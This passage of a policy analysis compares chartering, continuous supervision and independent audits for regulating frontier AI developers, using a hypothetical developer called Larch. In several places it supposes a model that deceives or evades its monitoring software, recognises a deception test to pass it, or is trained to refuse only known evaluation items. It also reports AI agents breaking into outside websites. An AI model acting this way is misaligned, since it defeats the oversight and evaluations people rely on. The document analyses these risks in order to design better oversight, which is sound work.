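Her plan for the largest companies resembles an even older kind of charter. Dayen (2026), introducing an interview with her in *Organized Money*, calls corporate charters "an old but reliable method" of regulation. Congress gave 20-year charters to the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and neither was renewed. The First Bank's renewal failed in 1811 by one vote in the House and the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. Congress voted to renew the Second Bank's charter in 1832, but President Andrew Jackson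 vetoed the bill. Many opponents thought the banks unconstitutional or too powerful, and they didn't have to prove a breach because the charters expired on their own. That is the strength of an expiry date, but it also means that a company's survival can depend on who holds office that year. American states also used to charter ordinary companies one at a time, but they largely stopped during the nineteenth century, partly because the practice encouraged favouritism and bribery.

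### Routine renewals and accidental refusals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has renewed the licences of more than 80 reactors since 2000, and as of 2025 it had never refused an application on its merits. A critic could fairly call renewal a formality, because by then the operator has a working plant, trained staff and customers who depend on it, and the regulator has already approved it once.

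Reviews may achieve something even when no renewal is refused, because operators who expect to fail may not apply. In the early 1990s the owner of Yankee Rowe, a small reactor in Massachusetts, was preparing to seek one of the first renewals when NRC staff questioned whether radiation had made the reactor vessel dangerously brittle. The owner shut the plant in 1991 and never restarted it, so it doesn't appear among the refusals. Operators who get a renewal also have to commit to inspecting and maintaining ageing parts. A better measure of an AI licensing scheme would count withdrawn applications and new conditions as well as refusals.

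Federal law also makes it unlikely that a company would lose its licence because the regulator failed to act on its renewal application. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the licence doesn't expire until the agency decides. The licence for Indian Point 2, a reactor north of New York City, reached its end date in 2013, and the plant ran for another five years before the NRC decided. The new AI authority would presumably have to follow this rule. If it fell behind, the small companies it had chartered could keep operating for years after their charters were due to expire.

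The rule doesn't bind Congress, which would decide on the large companies. Unless Jayapal's bill provided otherwise, a charter would lapse if Congress did nothing. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, a developer can release its model if the government misses the deadline.

Congress often misses deadlines, even for programmes that many of its members support. Section 702, a major foreign surveillance power, lapsed in June 2026 after repeated deadlock, although agencies expected to continue under existing certifications until March 2027 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A long-term renewal of a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats had also stalled (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). General AI legislation has been just as slow. Eleven bills from one bipartisan package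 cleared a House committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the package, called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

If 100 AI companies were worth more than $1 billion, Congress would have to pass an average of ten renewals a year, in addition to first approvals. Each would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress might pass them all in one large bill with little scrutiny, or let a careful company's charter lapse during an unrelated dispute. Either way, the public would learn little about safety. Letting the authority decide every renewal, with Congress able to overrule it by law, would avoid most of these problems, though a later section considers whether an agency should have that much power.

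Passing the framework in the first place would also be hard. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 they would need to end a filibuster. President Trump has publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry.

### Choosing the term

Ten years between renewals is a long time in AI. A company chartered in December 2016 would be due for its first renewal now. In December 2016, OpenAI was a year-old non-profit, and Google's researchers had not yet published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Anthropic, founded in 2021, would not face renewal until 2031. If an authority waited for those dates to apply new standards, the industry would by then be very different from the one it had chartered.

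Shortening the term makes investment riskier. Suppose investors think a company has a 5% chance of refusal each time it applies. Its chance of losing its licence over ten years is 5% with one renewal, but about 40% with a renewal every year. This slightly overstates the risk of short terms, since a company's record would affect its chances and an annual review might cover less. But lenders would still charge more to finance data centres if their money was tied up for longer than the licence lasts.

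*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade. About 80% of that, or roughly $414 billion, is reportedly non-cancellable, so the company would owe it with or without a licence. The piece argues that such commitments discourage a company from pausing. They would also discourage a regulator from refusing renewal, because a refusal could bankrupt the company and hurt its lenders and suppliers. Advocates of renewal might answer that investors who could lose their money at renewal would have a strong reason to ask about safety much earlier.

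Licence terms can vary. Under the EU's 2004 regulation on medicines, a new drug's first authorisation lasts five years and, once renewed, usually has no end date. This concentrates scrutiny on the years when regulators know least about the drug. The approach would suit AI less well, because an established developer's next model may be more dangerous than its first.

A regulator can also set shorter terms for riskier activities. In August 2020 Britain's nuclear regulator let a reactor with a cracked graphite core at Hunterston B in Scotland restart for about six months of operation, after which its operator needed permission again. An AI regulator could give a company a ten-year licence to operate, so that it could finance its data centres, but a much shorter permission for any model that came close to having a dangerous capability.

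### Revoking a charter or letting it lapse

Advocates of long terms rely on the authority's powers to act before a term ends. Jayapal says companies would have to comply continuously, and that those which break the conditions or endanger the public "would get shut down". If Larch discovered in November that its model was deceiving its monitoring systems, inspectors could order a shutdown that day without waiting for the next renewal, and the authorities could then decide whether to revoke the charter.

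Revoking a licence is hard. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it begins to withdraw the licence, except in cases of wilful misconduct or where public health or safety requires otherwise. The agency then has to prove its case, and the company can go to court. These rules protect companies from arbitrary officials, but they make revocation a poor remedy when a company has complied with every condition but fallen behind what regulators now think necessary. Non-renewal works better in that situation because the company has to show why its licence should be renewed.

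The authority could also solve the problem by adding conditions mid-term, usually with less disruption. If it can tighten Larch's security requirements in any month, it gains little by waiting for the licence to expire. Expiry matters more if the law restricts mid-term changes. The NRC, for instance, generally has to show that a new requirement on an existing reactor would bring a substantial safety benefit that justifies the cost, unless the requirement is necessary for adequate protection. Under such a law, renewal is useful if the review covers everything the law otherwise protects from change, which the NRC's renewal review does not.

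Regulators need a plan for what happens the day after they revoke a licence or refuse to renew it. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually takes control and moves the customers' accounts to another bank, often over a weekend. A developer that lost its licence would still have customers, and its servers would still hold the parameters of a model that the government had judged too risky for it to keep. Someone would have to guard those parameters, or a bankruptcy court might sell them to pay the developer's debts. Without such a plan, officials would be even more reluctant to refuse a renewal.

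## The case for continuous supervision

A national bank's charter no longer expires, but federal examiners monitor the largest banks all year. They read internal reports, question managers and can press for changes long before a bank breaks a law. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, which Peter Wills wrote for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that governments should oversee frontier AI companies in much the same way.

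Wills uses "supervision" to mean that officials can obtain private information from a company without first opening an investigation, and have discretion over what to do with it. Bank supervisors, for example, can read a risk assessment, interview a junior employee, or look at a new product before it goes on sale. If something worries them, they can give informal advice first, then issue orders and impose penalties if the advice has no effect. By contrast, an official who enforces a fixed rule usually has to wait for a breach, and a licensing authority has to wait for an application.

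Wills argues for continuous supervision because many of the most serious risks from AI are still speculative. A government that writes detailed rules now may burden companies for nothing and still miss the danger that eventually appears. Supervisors could begin by collecting information and passing good safety practices from one company to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. By then they would know the companies well, whereas an agency created after a disaster would spend its first year hiring people.

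Companies would not submit to this voluntarily, so Wills would have the law forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepts supervision. This resembles a licence because the activity is illegal by default, but the developer only has to agree to oversight, whereas a licence applicant has to show that its model or conduct is safe enough. Once it accepted supervision, Larch, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, could start its January training run without getting a safety case approved. Officials would then have to notice any problem and act on it.

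*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article that Wills was summarising, sets a demanding test for supervision because supervisors hold real power, sometimes with little accountability. Governments should supervise an industry only if no other kind of regulation would achieve their aims, those aims matter more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. The article concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

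The first part of that test is the hardest to establish. The audits that Illinois requires don't start until 2028, and no American regulator has ever licensed a frontier developer, so nobody can yet show that either approach would fail. The narrower claim that supervision adapts faster has better support. If researchers discover a new way for models to evade monitoring, a supervisor can ask every developer about it the following week, while a legislature might take years to add the question to a form.

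### How examiners follow one company

Continuous supervision depends on several flows of information. Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their businesses and risk controls, and the supervisors spend most of their time reading them. Software can handle some of the data. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body that polices American brokers, uses it to look for manipulation in records of securities trades. This works because the records arrive in a standard format.

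A manager's reasons for accepting a risk don't come in a standard format, so supervisors also hold regular meetings with people at every level, from the board down to the specialists. They ask unscheduled questions and occasionally examine one subject in depth. They usually start with the company's process for managing risk and leave the management itself to the company. They check the underlying data when a question is especially important or when the company's account looks wrong.

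Unscheduled questions matter because a company can prepare for a predictable test. If Larch knows that its annual review always uses the same 500 questions about biological weapons, it can train its model to refuse those and neglect the rest. If officials can ask for anything, it has more reason to fix the underlying problem, although it will presumably still prepare best for the subjects they are known to care about.

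Officials also ask better questions if they know the company well. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest and most important banking groups. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the national banks inside those groups, has long kept examiners in the banks' offices. British bank regulators mostly work from their own offices, which suggests that working inside the company is useful but not essential.

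The case for stationing inspectors on site is stronger at a nuclear plant, where officials need to see pumps and valves. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, created its resident inspector programme in the late 1970s and has normally kept at least two inspectors at each plant. They watch the control room, attend the operator's meetings and can go almost anywhere without notice. They don't run the plant or decide on their own to close it. They report to a regional office, which can send specialists, and the commission can issue orders. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, so two inspectors at each would be 108 people.

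The supervised companies pay for most of this supervision. Banks fund the OCC through fees, and the Federal Reserve charges the largest banking groups for the cost of supervising them and passes the money to the Treasury. Nuclear plant operators pay the NRC an annual fee of around $5 million for each operating reactor, plus roughly $300 for every hour that NRC staff spend on work specific to their plant, such as inspections.

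Few industries are supervised this closely, because it is worth paying for only where an accident would do great harm and there are few companies to watch. Frontier AI probably meets both conditions. If a team of 20 cost $500,000 a person each year, including equipment and support, Larch's share would be $10 million a year, or 0.5% of its $2 billion revenue. Five developers would need 100 supervisors. Finding 100 people who understand frontier models and would accept a government salary seems harder than paying for them. Wills thinks public service and the chance to make important decisions would attract some of them.

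These costs would be harder to justify if dangerous capabilities spread to 50 companies with cheaper models. Most of those companies would then have to be supervised less closely, as smaller banks are. A government can also become less willing to pay for supervision. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30%.

### What an AI supervisor would see

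Banking practice suggests what information an AI supervisor might want, and how often. The most useful daily information would come from the systems a developer already uses to monitor its models. Suppose Larch's software raises an alert whenever a model tries to reach a forbidden part of the company's network or alter its own logs. Supervisors could get a running count of the alerts, including how many staff had reviewed and how many were still open. Larch would report serious incidents at once. Officials wouldn't read every log, but they would need the right to see any of them, including the model's written reasoning, with customers' names removed.

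Every month Larch could send officials the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, including any tests it had abandoned halfway. It could also send a list of its internal deployment decisions, showing which models its staff were using, what each model could access and who had approved its use and access. Officials would go through the list with Larch's heads of safety and security and ask about the training planned for the following month. The main advantage of continuous supervision over a release-day review is that it covers the months of internal use before a release.

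*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have developers file disclosures with the American government on how far they had automated their own AI research. They would file these every quarter and after any material change. The government would examine developers itself and could also direct accredited private examiners to investigate particular concerns.

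Once a year, supervisors could spend several weeks on a deeper review and repeat some of Larch's most surprising tests. They would need a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can hide what a model knows. For some questions, they might also need to study the model's parameters and internal calculations. They would rarely need to see the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

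As Wills acknowledges, this access would give hackers good reason to attack the supervisor. If the government kept a copy of Larch's model, a foreign state would have a second place to steal it from. Supervisors can avoid most of this risk by examining the parameters on Larch's premises and taking no copy away, but they would still leave with notes and memories. An official who has seen the plans of two rival companies may know more about the frontier than almost anyone at either, and both companies will worry about where that official works next.

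Supervisors also depend on the company for most of what they read. Twenty people can't keep up with everything that thousands of employees write, so they work from summaries the company prepares. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives traded from its London office, although the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted important data about the trades from its reports to the OCC. It also found that the OCC had failed to follow up when other reports showed the traders exceeding their risk limits, a failure that fuller reports would not have fixed.

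Regulators can make evasion harder. Financial firms must keep records of business messages so that supervisors can read them later, though traders can still talk in person. A supervised company also has to deal with the same officials for years, and if they catch it hiding something, they can make supervision much more burdensome. One-off approvals and annual audits also rely on the company's information, and they give outsiders fewer chances to question it. The objection therefore applies to every design, but probably least to continuous supervision.

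With AI, the company may not know the truth either. Suppose the daily count of alerts at Larch falls by half after October's training. The model may be behaving better, or it may have learned to avoid the monitoring software. An official who saw only the count would be reassured. Someone who had followed Larch for a year might ask whether its engineers had tested the software since October by planting some bad behaviour to see whether it raised an alert. If they hadn't, running the test might uncover any deception before November.

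### When examiners get too close or wait too long

Officials who spend years with one company may come to serve its interests. Some hope to work there later at several times their government salary. Others get used to seeing risks as the company's staff do. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine its supervision of banks. One person he interviewed thought that this kind of capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job.

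This problem is worse under continuous supervision than under fixed public rules. Supervisors choose what to investigate and how hard to press, and they promise confidentiality so that companies will be open with them. As a result, hardly anyone outside can tell if an official is too lenient.

One remedy is to rotate examiners regularly. The NRC normally limits a resident inspector's time at one plant to seven years, and bank regulators commonly use about five. Either would be too long in AI, where a company's models and methods can change completely within that time. Moving examiners more often loses some of the knowledge that made a dedicated team worth having, but this may matter less than in banking because there are so few frontier developers. After two or three moves, an examiner would have worked on a large share of them and could tell when one company's explanation was unusual.

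A ban on taking jobs with supervised companies is harder to get right. American law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving government before they can work for a bank they oversaw. A ban of several years would remove more of the temptation, but it would put off many of the researchers an AI supervisor most needs to hire.

Supervisors can also ask every company the same question at once, such as how it limits what its AI agents can access. If one supervisory team always reports that its company is doing fine, the comparison may show that the team is too lenient. Bank supervisors used this method more after 2008, partly because they had studied each bank closely but missed the dangers that arose between banks. AI developers can endanger one another too, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

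Outside review is the other main remedy, and it works only if the reviewers can read the confidential files. A second agency or supervisors from another team could review the original supervisors' decisions. Under ARI's plan, the government would eventually assign an accredited private verifier to each area of risk, so a developer would no longer choose all its own verifiers. The government would also publish a yearly report of combined findings, which would give the public some information about the industry but could hide a supervisor's leniency towards one company.

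Supervisors who aren't captured may still wait too long. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors hadn't fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and did too little, too slowly, to make it fix the problems they had identified, even though they had the authority to do so.

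An AI supervisor would be under similar pressure to gather more evidence before acting, and the evidence would often be more ambiguous than a bank's accounts. The law could reduce this problem by specifying some responses in advance. For example, if Larch's staff discovered that a model had deceived the monitoring systems, the law could suspend internal use of the model until supervisors allowed it to resume. Supervisors would lose some of the flexibility that Wills values, but only where delay is most dangerous.

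Wills also worries about officials who do too much. They might make arbitrary decisions, obstruct useful products, leave companies unsure how to comply, or extend their remit from catastrophic risks to other complaints about AI. A narrow statute, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would help. These safeguards would also slow officials down, so a legislature has to decide whether it worries more about officials overreaching or acting too slowly.

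### The powers that governments have so far

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these don't settle whether a developer is complying, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer may have to give access to the model's source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

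This is supervision in Wills's sense, because the Commission can demand private information and choose how to respond. But the Act doesn't require a permanent team for each developer or a daily flow of data. Its duties also apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market. If Larch used a model only inside its American offices, the Commission would probably have no right to examine it.

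Britain has the technical staff for continuous supervision but few of the powers. Its AI Security Institute relies on voluntary access to models, which was interrupted this year when the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing had resumed and included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law could penalise a developer for refusing access, but an American company could not obey both governments if its own had forbidden it to comply.

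In its November report *Guardrails for Growth*, the House of Commons' business committee called for a new regulator, separate from the institute. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the proposed regulator would be able to require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and the institute would give them technical evidence.

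The committee's plan would cover models during development as well as after release, which is one of the main attractions of supervision. It would also require a new assessment after a material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use. That could work well for an obvious change like Larch's October training, but someone would have to watch closely to notice when gradual changes had become material.

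The British government's proposal is more modest, though people disagree about by how much. In October it added a clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The Bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model.

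Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power. The government could gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Miller works for HelmGuard, a security vendor that would benefit if companies monitored their agents more closely, but he supports his complaint with a Commons exchange from late November. When Chi Onwurah, an MP, asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Both descriptions could be accurate if the powers are wide but only an incident triggers them. In that case, officials still couldn't monitor a developer between incidents.

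Elle Smith also warns that Britain could lose access to the best models because of regulation. She cites GovAI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no law for supervising frontier developers, so supervision can't explain its 7%. The figures still show that companies sometimes launch later outside the United States, and a new supervisor could add to the delays if it often held up releases.

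Britain still relies on persuasion. Around the start of December, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

Australia plans to make more of this compulsory. In July its government promised national AI standards in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*. After OpenAI's agents got into a government health website, the government announced on 10 November that the standards would include binding safety rules for frontier companies and a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and keep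 security controls in place throughout development and deployment. The government hasn't yet said which companies the rules would cover, how quickly they would have to report, or how large the penalties would be. It had earlier aimed to introduce legislation by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

A parliamentary committee has since suggested how the independent evaluation could work. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee wants evaluators embedded in AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. Of these proposals, this comes closest to resident inspectors. Companies that train their models overseas could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, so they would not need to host a separate team from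 every country.

The committee would also bar regulators from imposing a penalty using information that a company had been obliged to disclose about possible unauthorised activity, although they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. This should make companies more willing to report their mistakes promptly. The main drawback is that a company might escape punishment for something serious if officials couldn't find separate evidence.

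Two developers had already promised something similar. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and said that Anthropic would accept them whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could learn a great deal, including about unreleased models, and the arrangement doesn't require legislation. But under a voluntary arrangement, the evaluator has only the access that the company agrees to and can't order the company to do anything. If Larch had such an evaluator in November, the evaluator might hear about the deception on the same day as the staff. Unless a law required disclosure, the evaluator's contract with Larch would determine whether they could tell the government.

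## The case for annual independent audits without a licence

A law requiring an annual audit gives an outsider the right to see a company's records, which a voluntary evaluator lacks, but it doesn't give anyone the power to refuse the company a licence. Its supporters want someone independent to check developers' safety claims without the government deciding who can build AI.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information won't create enough trust in developers. Companies have good reasons to keep many details secret, and most outsiders couldn't interpret the rest. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can use. A hospital buying an AI system could rely on the audit instead of hiring its own experts, and an insurer could use it to set a price. Audits would also help careful developers, because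 a careless rival can currently make the same safety claims at lower cost. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would probably gain business if audits became compulsory.

The paper presents auditing as a complement to regulation, so it doesn't show that audits should replace licences. A separate argument for replacing them is that an auditor's mistakes do less harm than a licensing authority's. If the authority wrongly refuses a licence to Larch, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, nobody gets the model and Larch may lose a year's revenue. If an auditor wrongly criticises Larch, the company can publish a rebuttal and keep selling. A hostile government could also delay a licence to punish Larch for its politics, but it would struggle to use an audit that way if Larch chose the auditor. The drawback is that Larch can also keep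 selling when the auditor's criticism is correct.

Audits can also start sooner than licensing, because an auditor only needs a claim to check, while a licensing authority needs some idea of what a model must do to pass. If Larch says it tests every model for hacking ability before its engineers use it, an auditor can check whether it does, even while experts disagree about how much hacking ability is too much. American financial auditing developed in a similar order. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 led to compulsory audits for companies that sold shares to the public, but the accountants' professional body didn't start issuing formal bulletins on accounting principles until 1939. However, accountants already had a long tradition of shared practice, which AI auditors lack.

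California's disclosure law follows similar reasoning. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. The law tries to avoid both problems by making companies produce evidence about risks that can inform later rules, and an audit would make that evidence more reliable.

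### One audit from start to finish

Suppose Larch promises in its safety framework that staff will test every model for dangerous capabilities before anyone uses it internally, that a senior safety officer will approve each internal use, and that engineers will review every alert from the monitoring software within two days. In January an auditor begins to examine the previous year.

She and Larch first agree on which period, models and parts of the company the audit will cover. Brundage and colleagues warn against too narrow a scope. An auditor who looked only at the model released in July could miss badly guarded servers, or a more capable model that Larch kept for its own staff. They want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The state laws mainly address catastrophic risk, so an audit under them would leave out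 most of the social harms.

The next step is to agree the criteria she will use to judge Larch. The promise about alerts is easy to check because it includes a number. If the framework had said only that engineers would review alerts "promptly", Larch could reasonably argue that a week was prompt.

The auditor also needs a right of access, because without one Larch could answer all her questions truthfully and never mention the log that mattered. The audit clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which closely resembles the Illinois one, gives the auditor a right to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can make her read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict her note-taking.

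Testing mostly means comparing records with promises. Suppose Larch put its models to 40 internal uses during the year. The auditor picks ten and compares the date of each approval with the date engineers started work. In two cases the engineers started first, so she checks the other 30 and finds one more. She also reruns a few of the capability tests, interviews the people who run the monitoring software, and looks for alerts that somebody closed without reading.

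Larch then sees her draft findings and can correct mistakes in them. It might show that the officer approved one of the three uses on time but filed the form late. Brundage and colleagues think companies should have this opportunity, within a formal process that stops them from pressing the auditor to soften her conclusions.

Now she has to decide how much the two remaining cases matter. Under the federal bill she must say whether Larch "substantially complied" with its framework and report any material deviations. Two late approvals out of 40 could be a clerical lapse, but they would look much worse if one concerned the model that deceived Larch's monitoring systems. Financial auditors have standard grades for such judgements. They can give a clean opinion, a qualified one that is clean apart from a stated problem, or an adverse one, or give none if they lack evidence. The federal bill has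 no such grades, so readers must judge how serious a problem is from the auditor's wording.

The published version must describe the auditor's methods, but Larch can black out trade secrets and security details if it explains why. Larch must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The auditor can recommend improvements, although the audit clause doesn't require Larch to adopt them. The following year's auditor would presumably start with the late approvals.

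Larch could have found the problem itself much earlier. Many large companies employ internal auditors, who check the company's controls but don't run them, and who usually report to the board. They work there all year and know where the records are, so they might have caught the first late approval in May. Outsiders have less reason to trust them because the company pays their salaries and can keep their reports private. An external auditor can save time by using their work after checking a sample of it. She should also examine whether they can reach the board without going through the managers they criticise, since both Illinois and the federal bill would have her assess the company's internal controls.

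### What a clean opinion leaves open

An audit against a company's own framework can penalise a company for promising more. If Larch promises to review alerts within two days and sometimes takes three, the auditor may report a deviation. A rival that promises only "periodic" review, and reads its alerts every three months, gets a clean report. Larch's lawyers might then advise it to promise less next year.

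An audit against an outside standard avoids this because the company doesn't write the criteria. But somebody else has to write them, which reopens the argument about standards that audits were supposed to postpone. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, told a panel in December that legislators must first define what an audit would measure. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO already has a standard for AI management, ISO 42001, and some developers are certified as meeting it. It covers how a company organises its work on AI but doesn't limit how dangerous a model can be.

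Legislators can also set minimum requirements for the framework and have the auditor check compliance with the resulting framework. California, New York and Illinois all list subjects that a framework must address, but a company can address a subject badly. The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements by regulation, within 180 days of the law passing, and review them every year. The under secretary could then require developers to review alerts within a fixed time, so the rival's vague promise would no longer be enough.

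Even then, a clean opinion wouldn't show that the model was safe. Suppose Larch promised to test its model for deception and did so in April, but the model passed because it recognised the test. The auditor would correctly find that Larch had kept its promise. She would have examined a sample of records from a past year and might have had no reason to doubt the result. The opinion also covers only the developer. A hospital that connects Larch's model to its patient records could create dangers that Larch's auditor never considered, so Brundage and colleagues want separate assessments of how people use models in high-risk settings.

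### Four levels of assurance

How much a reader should trust an audit also depends on how much the auditor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that could withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor. Higher levels cost more because the auditor checks more directly.

Level 1 corresponds to the best outside testing of AI systems at the start of 2026. The auditor has limited time and relies heavily on information from the company, so her conclusions are mostly limited to the system she tests. At Larch, she might spend three weeks testing the July model before its release, with access to some confidential documents. She could report on its hacking ability, assuming Larch had given her the right model and been truthful about how it trained the model.

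At Level 2 she gets more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. She might read the records of the decision to let engineers use the model in May and compare them with what the engineers told her. She could also ask whether a thief could have copied the model from Larch's servers.

Level 3 would leave fewer assumptions unchecked and cover the company's relevant systems and processes more completely. For example, the auditor might verify for herself that the model she tested was the one Larch's staff were using, and that Larch's computing records accounted for all its training runs. She could rule out significant deception by the company only at Level 4, where she would have to be able to detect a forged log or a hidden training run, and her checks would continue all year.

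The paper recommends Level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the best. It recommends that companies with the most advanced systems aim to reach Level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, so it calls for research and trial audits to develop them.

The Illinois audit is hard to place on this scale. It resembles Level 2 in examining the company's internal controls, but its main purpose is to check whether the company complied, which is narrower than what Brundage and colleagues would have auditors assess. They also think a yearly report is not enough. They would combine deep periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. This would be close to continuous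 supervision, except that the auditors would be private firms with no power to give orders.

The audit firms would also need supervision. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Like that board, it could inspect audit firms and bar those that do bad work. A later section considers whether auditors paid by the companies they check can be honest.

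### Illinois and the states that stopped short

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 at the end of May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Larch will therefore spend 2027 under the new rules with no compulsory outside check on its compliance, but the delay gives audit firms time to hire staff and develop their methods.

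The Act requires the audit only for large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. Its conflict-of-interest rules still let the company choose and pay its auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that Illinois added stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting, so staff may help the auditor. An engineer who knows about late approvals, for example, can save an auditor weeks of searching. The Act also prevents Illinois cities and counties from making their own AI rules.

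Companies that break the law face civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations. New York's law is similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty equals about four and a half hours of revenue for a company like Larch, which takes in $2 billion a year. A public finding that it broke its safety promises could cost it more than the penalty in lost customers.

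California's legislators have considered compulsory audits several times. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required them from 2026. An early version of SB 53, the law now in force, would have required them from 2030, but the legislature removed that provision before passing the bill. SB 53 instead requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved in testing a new model. A company that used no outside evaluators for a model could apparently comply by saying so.

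Two other Californian bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. That defence would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but a lenient certifier could have deprived an injured person of compensation. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. *Trust but Verify* concluded in November 2026 that California still needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

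An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual audit, but the sponsors dropped the requirement before the legislature voted in June 2025. The final law relies more on officials, setting up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

Utah may be the next state to try requiring audits. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, withdrew a frontier AI bill earlier this year and plans to bring it back. He told the December panel that Utah legislators were considering compulsory audits and trying to work out how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies pick and pay their auditors.

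### The FRONTIER Act before and after November

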